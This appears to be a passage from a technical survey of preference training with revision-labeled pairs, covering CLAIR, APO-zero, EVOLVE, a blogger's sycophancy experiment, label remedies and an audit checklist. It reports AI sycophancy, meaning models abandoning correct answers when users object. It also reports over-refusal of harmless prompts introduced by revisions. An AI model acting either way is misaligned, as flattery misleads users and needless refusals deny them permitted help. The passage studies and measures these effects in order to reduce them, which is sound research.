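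| Stronger Preferred | A fresh answer by GPT-4-turbo | Llama's draft | 24% | 1,607 |

Even "minimal" revisions averaged more than a thousand single-character edits. The UltraFeedback answers share few tokens, but their edit distance is low because they are shorter than the others.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also discarded revisions that changed the draft's length too much, mostly cases where GPT-4-turbo had misunderstood the request, which left about 29,000 CLAIR pairs. This filter probably removed some degenerate edits, but nobody checked whether the remaining revisions were better than their drafts.

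### An objective that controls both answers

DPO only widens the gap between the two answers, so it can make the chosen answer less likely. Anchored preference optimization (APO) sets a direction for each answer separately. Its main variant, APO-zero, uses the same implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ as DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

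An implicit reward of zero means that an answer is as likely as it was before training. The loss falls when the chosen answer's reward rises above zero and when the rejected answer's reward falls below it.

Suppose training moves the chosen answer's reward to −1 and the rejected answer's to −3. The gap is 2, and the DPO loss is 0.13. Rewards of +1 and −1 have the same gap and therefore the same DPO loss. The APO-zero loss is −0.22 in the first case and −0.46 in the second, so APO-zero favors the second, in which the chosen answer becomes more likely.

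DPO and APO-zero also differ in how they weight pairs that the model ranks opposite to the label. APO-zero weights each answer's update by $\sigma(\hat r)(1-\sigma(\hat r))$, which is 0.25 at a reward of zero and shrinks as the reward moves away from zero in either direction. If a model gives the chosen answer a reward of −3 and the rejected one +3, DPO applies a weight of 0.998 to the pair, nearly its maximum, while APO-zero applies 0.045 to each answer. The smaller weight should do less damage when the label is wrong, although the CLAIR experiments did not test this.

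Raising the chosen answer's probability makes sense only if that answer is good. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) accordingly describes APO-zero as suited to data whose chosen answers are desirable examples. For data whose chosen answers are worse than what the model already writes, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose APO-down, which lowers the probability of both answers but lowers the rejected answer's more.

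### What CLAIR achieved

The team trained Llama for 18 epochs on each dataset and saved a copy after every epoch. They tested the copies on two versions of MixEval-Hard, from June and August 2024, which contain different questions with known answers. Before training, Llama scored 41.45% and 40.5%. The table gives the best gain among the 18 copies in percentage points, with the average gain in parentheses, and the change in answer length for the best copies:

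| Dataset | Training | June version | August version | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | APO-zero | +7.65 (+2.93) | +5.95 (+4.39) | +520 |
| CLAIR | DPO | +0.55 (−1.68) | +5.05 (+2.77) | +966 |
| CLAIR | APO-down | −1.05 (−5.22) | −1.20 (−3.61) | +2,559 |
| CLAIR | Fine-tuning on revisions | +0.95 (−1.63) | +2.70 (+0.92) | +6,108 |
| Judged, Llama's answers | APO-zero | +4.65 (+0.02) | +5.35 (+2.19) | +484 |
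| Judged, Llama's answers | DPO | +4.00 (+0.56) | +5.20 (+2.71) | +341 |
| Stronger Preferred | APO-zero | −1.70 (−2.72) | −4.85 (−12.02) | +243 |
| Stronger Preferred | DPO | −5.00 (−6.94) | −3.10 (−4.40) | +597 |
| Stronger Preferred | Fine-tuning on GPT-4-turbo's answers | +2.45 (+0.49) | +5.05 (+2.73) | +1,883 |

The gain of 7.65 points closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo. With DPO, however, judged pairs did clearly better than CLAIR on the June version and about equally well on the August one. The revision-labeled pairs had an advantage only when combined with an objective that fit them. (The judged answers from other models were mostly by models weaker than Llama, and did best with APO-down, gaining 2.70 and 4.80 points.)

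The exact size of the gain is uncertain. Picking the best of 18 copies by their scores on the test favors lucky results. With 988 questions in the June version, a single score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the 7.65-point gain, but it could explain much of CLAIR's three-point lead over the judged pairs. CLAIR's higher averages are better evidence for that lead.

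Another test in the same paper suggests that training details matter a lot. The APO-zero loss is a sum of one term for each answer, so it doesn't need pairs. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues split the pairs into single answers and trained with the same terms, the best gain on the June version dropped from 7.65 to 1.40 points, though little should have changed except how training grouped the answers into steps. KTO, applied to the same single answers, gained 3.75 points on the June version and 5.80 on the August one.

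The June gain was also uneven. Accuracy on trivia questions rose from 34.3% to 49.2%, which accounts for about half of the gain, while accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. Edits to general chat answers are very unlikely to have taught Llama enough facts to explain the trivia gain, so it may have become better at stating facts it already knew. Trivia scores also rose after training on judged pairs, but by less.

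### When a stronger model's answer always wins

The failure of Stronger Preferred shows how much it helps to revise a draft instead of writing a fresh answer. GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers in both Stronger Preferred and CLAIR, and both datasets label answers by origin, but only CLAIR's chosen answers are revisions. Fine-tuning on the fresh answers improved Llama, but training it to prefer them to its own answers made it worse.

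D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant differences between two separately written answers. On held-out pairs, the training curves for CLAIR and Stronger Preferred looked very similar, so they did not show that one model was improving and the other deteriorating.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, provide a formula for how well an irrelevant feature predicts the label. Take a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as bullet points. Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen answers that have it and $p_r$ the share of rejected ones. A classifier that sees only this feature, and guesses when the two answers are alike, picks out the chosen answer with accuracy

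$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Curci and colleagues derive this for answers written independently, but it also holds for a draft and its revision, because the accuracy depends only on the share of drafts and the share of revisions that have the feature. Suppose that 60% of GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers use bullet points and 20% of Llama's drafts do. Bullet points then predict the label 70% of the time. If GPT-4-turbo instead copies most of each draft, so that 25% of its revisions have bullet points, they predict it 52.5% of the time. Small edits make the label harder to predict from a feature only if they keep the two shares close together.

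An overall average can hide these differences. One model might use more headings than the other in math answers and fewer in stories, so that headings don't predict the label across the whole dataset. But the model trained on this data can recognize the topic and learn a separate shortcut for each one.

Curci and colleagues then tested the rule that a larger model's answer always beats a smaller one's. They kept the prompts of an existing dataset, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, and replaced the answers with pairs from two models. The original data improved all six models they trained. When Qwen3-4B's answer was always preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's, half of the six got worse, and the rest stayed the same or improved much less than with the original data. A seventh model, OLMo2-1B-SFT, gained 4.80 points on average from the original data and lost 0.14 from the replacements,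 averaged over several pairs of models.

Unlike the replacement data, the original data used a judge, and its answers came from more models. To separate the effects of these two differences, Curci and colleagues drew answers from more models but still labeled them by size. This recovered part of the loss for most of the trained models, which suggests that the regular style difference caused some of the loss.

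These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose size-based labels worked about as well as GPT-4o's. How well size-based labels work seems to depend on the models involved. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model trained with both kinds of label, reports that size-labeled and GPT-judged pairs improved different abilities and that combining them gave better overall performance. Before filtering, the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one by at least 564 tokens in a fifth of the size-labeled pairs, and by at least 538 tokens in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs.

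Training on the size-labeled pairs also made OLMo 3 more sycophantic. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked the model factual questions that it could answer, then told it that it was wrong. The share of right answers it abandoned rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after. In the size-labeled data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, and the larger model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in.

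When Blank and colleagues trained only on the size-labeled pairs, the rate reached 35%, and when they reversed the labels, it fell to 0.6%. Yet in the training data they found no example of a model giving in this way. Across 15 models trained on different pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the two teachers' rates predicted the trained model's rate well ($R^2 = 0.76$).

APO-zero made the model at least as sycophantic as DPO did, whereas fine-tuning on the chosen answers increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO. An anchored objective such as APO-zero controls whether the chosen answer becomes more likely, but the model still learns whatever distinguishes the two writers. A revision that copies most of its draft should have fewer of the reviser's traits than a fresh answer, although Blank and colleagues did not test revisions.

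### EVOLVE: the fourth answer always beats the first

Self-revision can also work without a stronger model if the model first learns to revise. In their EVOLVE method, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025, *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization*) had Llama-3.1-8B answer a prompt and then improve its answer three times. One version of the method always labeled the first answer as rejected and the fourth as chosen.

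The refinement request is for a clearer, more accurate and more concise answer. It includes no critique or principle, and the model may start over if the draft is poor, so the edits can be large.

Before making any automatically labeled pairs, the researchers trained the model on externally labeled preference data in two steps. They fine-tuned it to write the chosen answer both from scratch and when shown the rejected one. They then trained it on 30,000 UltraFeedback pairs with a mixture of DPO and a refinement loss. Let $\Delta_l$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of writing the better answer rather than the worse one when the prompt displays the worse one. Let $\Delta_w$ be the same quantity when the prompt displays the better one. The refinement loss is

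$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SR}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\tfrac12 - \beta\Delta_l\big)^2 + \big(\tfrac12 - \beta\Delta_w\big)^2\Big]$$

This loss reaches zero when both quantities equal $1/(2\beta)$, or 10 at $\beta = 0.05$. A fully certain label therefore has a finite target, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The refinement loss made up 80% of the mixture and DPO the other 20%.

The automatic labels came next, in two rounds with 5,000 and 10,000 new prompts. Zeng and colleagues compared the results with SPIN and with Self-Rewarding, in which a model scores several of its own answers and trains on its preferences. They also tried EVOLVE with a separate reward model choosing the pairs. These are win rates for answers given in one go, without refinement:

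| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, round 1 | Round 2 | Arena-Hard, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 15.5% | 13.2% | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| Self-Rewarding | 19.3% | 18.2% | 14.2% | 15.9% |
| EVOLVE, fourth answer always chosen | 23.9% | 28.4% | 22.0% | 24.9% |
| EVOLVE, reward model chooses | 32.7% | 45.0% | 31.9% | 38.0% |
| EVOLVE, reward model chooses among unrefined samples | 28.7% | 40.7% | 29.8% | 37.1% |

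EVOLVE started these rounds with a length-adjusted score of 19.1% on AlpacaEval and a score of 17.4% on Arena-Hard. The two rival methods, SPIN and Self-Rewarding, started slightly lower. The automatic label improved EVOLVE in both rounds, while SPIN and Self-Rewarding stagnated or declined. EVOLVE's MT-Bench score hardly changed, moving from 7.0 to 7.1 with one grader and from 7.6 to 7.7 with another.

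Zeng and colleagues also estimated label accuracy with a reward model, which scored the fourth answer above the first in 68.4% of the first round's pairs and 62.7% of the second's. A second reward model gave nearly the same figures. By this measure, about a third of the labels were wrong, but the model still improved. For Self-Rewarding, the chosen answer scored higher only about half the time, no better than random labels, so always preferring the revised answer can be more accurate than relying on an unreliable judge.

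A good judge made a much larger difference than refinement did. After two rounds, the automatic label on refined answers gave a win rate of 28.4% on AlpacaEval, while a reward model choosing among ordinary samples gave 40.7%. Adding refinement raised this to 45.0%. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers used a higher $\beta$ with the automatic label, 0.05 instead of 0.01. They explain that its noisier pairs needed stronger regularization, a tighter limit on how far training could move the model.

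Without the preparatory training, the rule would probably have failed. Zeng and colleagues asked three ordinary chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to refine their answers three times, testing each model with three different requests. In all nine combinations of model and request, the average reward score was lower after the third refinement than before the first. With the request that EVOLVE uses, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 7.77 to 5.47 and Gemma-2-9B's from 10.38 to −2.44. Always labeling the third refinement as the preferred answer would have trained these models toward worse answers on average. Ma and colleagues found that similar models improved their answers when asked for something better, so the result also depends on the request, the exact model and the grader.

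In a related method, from *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (2024), a model trained as a "response improver" rewrites drafts, and an added filter keeps only pairs with a large gap in score. In Zeng and colleagues' replication, this method raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 17.9% to 23.5% in the first round, and a second round brought no further gain. Filtering alone therefore doesn't explain EVOLVE's best results.

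### A sycophancy experiment by one blogger

The third success deserves more caution because it comes from one person's blog and involves a single model. In *Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried*, the blogger fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic and then tried to remove the sycophancy. The constitution had seven principles, including one against changing an answer just because the user disagrees. Qwen2.5-72B criticized and rewrote each draft under one randomly chosen principle. After duplicates and malformed or repetitive texts were removed, 2,683 pairs remained.

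The blogger used the same revisions in two ways. On a scale where lower is better, the sycophancy scores were:

| Model | Sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.256 |
| After training to be sycophantic | 0.447 |
| Then fine-tuned on the revisions | 0.348 |
| Then trained with DPO, revision chosen and draft rejected | 0.166 |

DPO made the model less sycophantic than it was originally, while fine-tuning removed only about half of the added sycophancy. The blogger concludes that the model learned the tone of the revisions from imitation and learned what was wrong with its drafts from contrast. But fine-tuning ran for 40 steps and DPO for 160, at the same learning rate, so part of the difference may come from the number of updates.

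Some of the remaining answers are only partly successful. Lychee flesh is white, but when a user who thought it was pink asked about it, the sycophantic model agreed with the user. The DPO-trained model said that the flesh is white or pale pink and told the user, "Your initial thought is close".

The model may also have learned a style shortcut. By the end of DPO training, it ranked every pair correctly, but in an earlier check on 50 prompts, a judge had found sycophancy in only about a quarter of the sycophantic model's answers. If the training drafts were similar, many had no sycophancy to remove, and the model probably recognized their revisions by other features, such as the larger model's writing style.

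That earlier check tested whether the 8-billion-parameter model could revise its own answers. On 25 prompts in which the user made a factual claim, self-revision improved four answers and worsened none. On 25 prompts that asked for feedback on the user's work, it improved none and worsened two. The blogger therefore chose the larger reviser, and acknowledges that the result is closer to learning from a stronger model than to self-critique.

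Blank and colleagues' finding helps explain why labeling by origin reduced sycophancy here but increased it in OLMo 3. The less sycophantic model wrote the chosen answers here, whereas the more sycophantic one wrote them in OLMo 3's data.

### Comparing the three cases

The three experiments differ in almost every design choice:

| | CLAIR | EVOLVE | Sycophancy experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviser | GPT-4-turbo, a much stronger model | The model itself, after training to refine | Qwen2.5-72B, nine times as large |
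| Size of edit | Minimal, with sound parts copied | Three rewrites, free to start over | One rewrite under a principle |
| Objective | APO-zero | Mostly the refinement loss, some DPO | DPO |
| Main evaluation | Questions with known answers | Model judges, partly adjusted for length | A model judge, with no adjustment for length |

In all three experiments, the developers had good reason to expect better answers from the reviser. EVOLVE's reviser was no larger than the model in training, but before the automatic rounds began, refining answers three times already raised the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 19.1% to 28.8%. After two rounds of training on automatic labels, the model's direct answers reached 28.4%, about the same as its earlier refined answers. This fits the argument in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen answers matters more than that of the rejected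 ones.

Small edits seem helpful but not essential. CLAIR used them and worked, while training on Stronger Preferred pairs, for which the same strong model wrote unrelated answers, did harm. EVOLVE also worked, with much freer rewriting, but one model wrote both answers in each pair, so the pairs lacked the difference in style between two models.

The choice of objective mattered most in CLAIR. APO-zero gives less weight to pairs that the model keeps ranking against their labels, and EVOLVE's refinement loss has a finite target. Both features should limit the effect of wrong labels. Plain DPO, which has neither feature, succeeded in the sycophancy experiment and on one of CLAIR's two test versions, so the automatic label can work without them.

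Length bias is least serious for CLAIR's main result, because MixEval-Hard checks answers against known correct ones. On the length-adjusted AlpacaEval, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 5.08 points, and the best model trained on judged pairs gained 7.63. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues doubt that the adjustment is reliable for a model that always writes long answers, because the adjustment has to estimate how good shorter answers from that model would be. EVOLVE's AlpacaEval win rate rose by 9.3 points with the adjustment and 11.1 without it, so length probably explains only a small part of that gain. EVOLVE's Arena-Hard scores are not adjusted for length.

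The sycophancy experiment is the most vulnerable to artifacts. The median revision was 432 characters long and the median draft 368, so DPO could have trained the model to write longer answers, and the judge could then have scored those answers higher for their length. Qwen2.5-72B was both the reviser and the judge, and may have favored answers that resembled its own. The blogger suggests repeating the comparison with SimPO, which adjusts for length during training, but has not done so.

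## Ways to check or correct the label

A developer with a set of revision-labeled pairs can drop some of them, have a judge relabel them, make the labels less certain, or replace the drafts with other rejected answers. These remedies fix different faults. (Cleaning the text removes loops and emojis, and an anchored objective such as APO keeps the chosen answer from becoming less likely, but neither corrects a wrong label.)

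### The toy model with other labels

In the toy reward from earlier, $r = a\,s + b\,q$, every revision scores one point higher than its draft on style. On quality, it scores one point higher in 70% of pairs and one point lower in the other 30%. Under the automatic label, the style weight $a$ grows without limit, while the quality weight $b$ settles near 0.42.

If the developer drops the pairs whose revision is worse, every remaining label is correct, but every remaining revision also has more of the revision style than its draft. The loss is $-\log\sigma(a+b)$, so training that starts from zero raises the weights on quality and style equally. The model then gives the same score to a worse answer written like a revision and a better one written like a draft.

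Now suppose that a perfect judge labels every pair and the draft wins 30% of them:

$$L = -0.7\log\sigma(a+b) - 0.3\log\sigma(b-a)$$

This is the loss for the automatic label with style and quality exchanged. The weight on quality now grows without limit, and the weight on style settles near 0.42. Style's weight stays limited because some drafts win, and only those pairs have a chosen answer with less of the revision style. It stays above zero because revisions still win more often than they lose. Keeping equal numbers of revision wins and draft wins would bring it to zero, but would discard 40 of every 100 pairs.

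A soft label replaces certainty with a probability $p$ that the revision is better. If $d$ is the revision's lead in reward, the loss for one pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

and it is lowest at $d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, written $\operatorname{logit}(p)$. In the toy model the lead is $a+b$ for a better revision and $a-b$ for a worse one. If the average label is $p_+$ for better revisions and $p_-$ for worse ones, then

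$$a = \tfrac12\big[\operatorname{logit}(p_+) + \operatorname{logit}(p_-)\big], \qquad b = \tfrac12\big[\operatorname{logit}(p_+) - \operatorname{logit}(p_-)\big]$$

A developer who knows only that 70% of revisions are better might label every pair 0.7. This caps the style weight at 0.85 but leaves quality with none, because good and bad revisions get the same label. The table gives the weights for each remedy. Its last column is the probability that the model prefers a worse answer in revision style to a better one in draft style:

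| Labels | Style weight | Quality weight | Worse answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | No limit | 0.42 | Approaches 100% |
| Automatic, worse revisions dropped | No limit | Equal to style | 50% |
| Perfect judge, drafts can win | 0.42 | No limit | Approaches 0% |
| 0.7 on every pair | 0.85 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.9 for better revisions, 0.1 for worse | 0 | 2.20 | 10% |
| 0.6 for better revisions, 0.4 for worse | 0 | 0.41 | 40% |
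| Automatic, both answers in revision style | 0 | 0.85 | 30% |

### Filters

Developers already filter judged pairs in ways that would also suit revisions. For a dataset on psychological reframing, *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) requires a minimum gap between the two answers' scores and removes pairs with a ROUGE-L overlap above 0.95 as near-duplicates. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* excludes pairs in which one answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other.

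Some evidence supports requiring a gap in reward between the two answers. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) drew 200 answers to each prompt and trained models on pairs from different points of the reward distribution. Training on pairs with a small gap worked poorly. The best pairs usually combined an answer two standard deviations above the mean reward with another two standard deviations below it.

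Each filter can fail. If every revision is 10% longer than its draft, all the pairs pass the length test, and length still predicts every label. A near-duplicate filter removes pairs in which the revision only rewords a harmful draft, but it could also remove a pair in which the revision changes "500 mg" to the correct "50 mg". Sending near-duplicates to a judge is safer than deleting them.

Huang and Goyal combine gap and distance in one measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

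$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, according to a reward model. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of tokens that must change to turn one answer into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the model before training. A high score means a large improvement from few changes, and a negative score means that the reward model gives a higher reward to the answer labeled as rejected.

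Across Huang and Goyal's datasets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances. DCRM is also lower when labels are wrong. On the pairs of Gemma and Mistral answers, using the reward model to pick the winner instead of always choosing Gemma's answer raised average DCRM from 0.43 to 1.13 (in the paper's scaled units), although the texts were the same. Huang and Goyal then searched existing pools of answers for the pairs with the highest DCRM, and training on those pairs gave better results than training on the original selection.

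DCRM can score a near-copy above a revision with a much larger reward gain. A revision that changes 100 tokens, shifts the log-probability by 20 and gains 0.04 in reward has a DCRM of about 0.00008. A near-copy that changes one token, shifts the log-probability by 1 and gains 0.002 scores about 0.00017, twice as much, even though such a small gain is probably noise. A developer who selects revisions by DCRM should therefore also set a minimum reward margin. DCRM also doesn't measure whether the same differences recur across pairs, so a short flourish at the end of every revision lowers each pair's score very little.

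### Revising and then judging

A judge can show that it is wrong to assume an answer is better because of how it was produced. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) sampled two answers to each prompt with an instruction to be extremely detailed and two without it, expecting the detailed ones to be better. Its judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored the detailed answers lower. Because the pairs were chosen by score, the mistake did no harm. Always preferring the detailed answer would have trained the model toward answers that this judge rated worse.

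Cayir and colleagues had a model judge its own revisions and stop once it no longer preferred the latest version. They compared this with revising for the same number of rounds without a judge. After one or two rounds, GPT-4 preferred each method's answers about half the time. After more rounds, it preferred the judged version up to 72.5% of the time. The judge probably accepted most early revisions, which would leave both methods with the same text. A single round of revision, as in the Hugging Face recipe, might therefore gain little from such a judge on ordinary prompts. The judge could help more on harmless prompts revised under a harm principle, since many of those revisions may deserve rejection.

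The judge was also least reliable on the decisions that mattered most. When it saw the same pairs again in random order, it always confirmed its choice of the first revision over the draft, but agreement fell to 80% within four revisions. Its choice between the last accepted version and the rejected one that ended the loop was close to random.

Each version the loop accepts beats the one before it, so preference pairs made from neighboring accepted versions would all favor the later text. In the toy model, this amounts to dropping bad revisions, and style still increases along with quality. Rejected final revisions could supply pairs that the earlier version wins, but the judge was guessing on those pairs.

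Cayir and colleagues fine-tuned models on the final answers rather than on pairs. Llama 3.1-8B scored 7.5 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.9 after fine-tuning on the original answers. They trained no model on revisions made without a judge, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the judge.

### Recorded rules in place of a verdict

Lyu and Rahmani replaced the judge's overall verdict with a series of small decisions that anyone can inspect. Llama-3.3-70B records a prompt's topic, whether the prompt asks for a method or for steps, and whether it has an educational, historical or fictional frame. It also records whether each answer refuses and whether it contains useful information. Eight fixed rules turn these records into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst:

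1. Helpful compliance
2. Justified refusal
3. Partial compliance
4. Unjustified refusal
5. Harmful compliance

If both answers get the same verdict, the pair is left out. Under these rules, a helpful draft would be preferred over a revision that needlessly refuses. Pairs of two justified refusals would be dropped, as would pairs where the revision only adds a warning to a harmful draft, because no rule covers warnings. The rules would not remove the style difference from pairs where the revision is preferred, and they can't rank two helpful answers.

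Lyu and Rahmani tested the labels on pairs of ordinary sampled answers, not on revisions. The drop in benign refusals reported earlier, from 45.2% to 40.8%, came from training Gemma-4-12B-it on these labels.

Lyu and Rahmani also compared the rules with a direct judge, in which the same Llama model gave a verdict on each answer in a single step. They trained Gemma again on the 443 pairs where both methods gave a preference. Gemma refused 40.5% of benign prompts when trained on the rules' labels and 45.6% when trained on the judge's, the latter about the same as before training. Refusals of toxic prompts did not differ detectably. The two sets of labels agreed on 350 pairs, so reversing the other 93 was enough to shift over-refusal by five points. But the rule-based method had selected the pairs, which may have favored it, and Lyu and Rahmani call the comparison exploratory.

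The records can be wrong. Compared with six human raters, Llama wrongly marked 43 of 182 prompts as asking for step-by-step instructions and missed none that did. On a sensitive topic, this mistake can make an unjustified refusal count as justified. With this method, a developer can find such mistakes and recompute the labels without running the model again.

### Soft and clamped labels in Constitutional AI

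Bai and colleagues suspected that their soft labels worked better than labels of 0 or 1 because the feedback model was calibrated, meaning it was right about as often as its probabilities implied. The toy model is consistent with this explanation, since calibrated labels of 0.9 and 0.1 give quality a finite weight and style no weight.

The labels produced after step-by-step reasoning were overconfident. The team clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a fixed range to the nearest end of it, rather than sampling several lines of reasoning for each pair and averaging the results. A range of 20% to 80% improved results slightly, and 40% to 60% improved them further. These were impressions from reading the models' answers, and the team published no scores for each setting.

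Clamping weakens the preference but doesn't change which answer the judge favored. A weaker reward gives more relative weight to the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which probably explains why answers became less extreme.

The work above used judged pairs. Clamping the automatic label would give every pair a label of 0.6, regardless of what the revision was like. In the toy model, style would then get a weight of 0.41 and quality a weight of zero. A uniform soft label can limit the damage, but teaching the model about quality requires some comparison of the answers.

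### A rejected answer in the same style

Another remedy keeps the labels but changes the rejected answer. The reviser rewrites each draft twice, once to follow the principle and once in response to a general request for improvement that doesn't mention the principle. The principled revision remains the preferred answer, and the neutral rewrite replaces the draft as the rejected one. Because the reviser produced both, any changes it makes regardless of the request should appear in both answers. For a closer match, the neutral rewrite should also follow a critique, such as one about clarity.

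For this to work, neutral rewrites must carry the reviser's style. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) provides good evidence that they do. Three models rewrote 300 personal narratives, and the researchers measured 13 features of style. When given only a generic request to improve the text, every model changed all 13 features significantly, and 59% of the changes were large by the usual standard. All three models used fewer contractions, less first person, more varied vocabulary and more elaborate punctuation than the original stories.

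*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how much one attribute, such as positive sentiment, affects a reward model's score. It has GPT-4o rewrite a negative answer as a positive one, then rewrite that version back into a negative one, and compares the scores of the two rewrites. GPT-4o also fixes typos when it rewrites, so comparing the original answer with the positive rewrite would mix the effect of sentiment with the effect of fixing typos. Both rewrites have the typos removed, so the difference between their scores doesn't include that effect.

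Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives an unbiased estimate if a rewrite's side effects are the same in both directions and add to the reward independently of the attribute. Constitutional revision probably violates the first condition, because the principle prompts apologies and warnings that a neutral rewrite instruction would not. Style matching is therefore likely to remove polish and stock phrasing but leave much of the lecturing tone.

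No one seems to have trained a model on pairs matched in this way. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) tested the closest method, which generates one answer from a prompt asking for the wanted trait and another from a prompt asking for its opposite, then labels the first as preferred. The two prompts had nearly identical wording so that the answers would differ in little else. Human raters found the resulting models at least as good as models trained on ordinary judged pairs in every comparison, and often much better.

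Two other datasets control how the rejected answer differs from the chosen one. *VaPR* (2025), on questions about images, creates rejected answers by making targeted changes to the chosen ones, which keeps length and style similar even in long answers. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), on extracting information from pairs of stories, takes rejected answers from a weaker model's mistakes and alters a correct answer only when no suitable mistake is found. Its most common type of rejected answer replaces a correct item with a wrong one, which keeps the number of items the same, so length reveals less about the label.

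Style matching has drawbacks too. A reviser asked only for general improvement may remove the harm anyway, leaving two nearly equal answers. The automatic label is also still wrong wherever the principled revision is worse. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that the quality of chosen answers matters more than that of rejected ones, so a better-matched rejected answer can't make up for a poor revision.

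### The cost and the errors of a judge

Cost is a weak reason not to have a model judge each pair. Lambert puts the price of a model's preference at under a cent, so judging the 21,300 DPO pairs in the Hugging Face recipe would cost less than $213. Judging each pair in both orders, to cancel any bias toward the first answer, would double that. The recipe already involves generating a draft, a critique and a revision for each prompt, all of them longer than a verdict.

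Accuracy is a better reason. Yang and colleagues took the pairs they had labeled by prompt and had the LLaMA model that wrote the answers label them again as a judge. They trained a model on each set of labels, and GPT-4 compared the results. The table shows how often it preferred the model trained on the automatic labels:

| Test | 7B writer and judge | 30B writer and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% |
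| Helpfulness on harmful prompts | 75.8% | 53.2% |
| Helpfulness on ordinary prompts | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% |

The small model was much better at writing two contrasting answers than at telling them apart. With the larger model, the judge's labels were about as good as the automatic ones overall and clearly better for outlines. These were base models from 2023, and current judges are far stronger. But a developer who uses a small model as its own judge could still get worse labels than the automatic ones.

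Errors that the judge shares with the reviser are harder to detect. If a judge picks the revision in 95% of the pairs where it is better and 30% of the pairs where it is worse, the formulas above give style a weight of 1.05 and quality a weight of 1.90. If the judge misses the same errors as the reviser and picks 60% of the worse revisions, the weights become 1.67 for style and 1.27 for quality. Style outweighs quality whenever the judge picks the revision in more than half of the pairs where it is worse. Asking the same judge again doesn't help, because it tends to repeat the error.

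A model that overlooked a fault while revising may overlook it again while judging, or overrate its own repair. These shared errors are different from a bias toward its own writing. Guey and Bougault found no sign that models resist valid edits to their own text. In an earlier round of their study, the models that wrote the text accepted the same share of edits as other models did, 84.0%.

When an outside model both revises and judges, it may also favor its own writing. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting answers in another style reduced this self-preference but did not eliminate it. The measured bias fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3% to 1.4% for the 70B version. Using a judge from a different model family than the reviser avoids the most direct form of the problem, though models from different families can still share errors.

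A small set of human labels shows how far to trust any judge. *TUR-DPO* (2026) had two people label each of 200 examples per domain, resolved their disagreements, and used the results to adjust the judge's probabilities. It kept uncertain pairs but gave them less weight in training.

### A short audit

A developer can run five checks on a revision-labeled dataset, four of them before any training:

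1. **Origin classifier.** Train a simple linear classifier to tell revisions from drafts, and test it on prompts it hasn't seen. Accuracy near 100% means that a model can learn the label from surface features. Accuracy near 50% isn't the goal either, since a useful revision should differ from its draft. Wang and colleagues found that models were safest when chosen and rejected answers were moderately easy to separate. The classifier's most heavily weighted words often show what gives revisions away.

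2. **Length difference.** Count how often the revision is longer, because an average can hide a consistent small difference. If it is longer in 80% of pairs, a model can get 80% of the labels right from length alone. The same count works for emojis, bullet points and stock phrases. The developers of *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project on engaging chat models, track such features in preferred and rejected answers throughout training and update the list as the model changes.

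3. **Edit distance.** Sort the pairs by how much the revision changed, and read some from both ends. Near-copies may contain harmful drafts with one word replaced. Complete rewrites may have little to do with the draft.

4. **Blind comparison.** Have people compare about 200 pairs in random order, without telling them which answer is the revision, and let them answer "equal". Draw half of the pairs from harmless prompts and report the two halves separately. If 70% of 100 revisions are better, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. Then run the origin classifier on the pairs in which people preferred the draft. If it still recognizes the revisions, it has found something other than improvement.

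5. **Refusals of harmless prompts.** Count the pairs in which only the revision refuses and those in which only the draft does. If the first number is much larger, relabel or remove the needless refusals before training. Afterward, test the model on a hard set such as OR-Bench-Hard, compare it with the model from before DPO, and have a judge model or a person read the answers, since a search for refusal phrases misses polite lectures.
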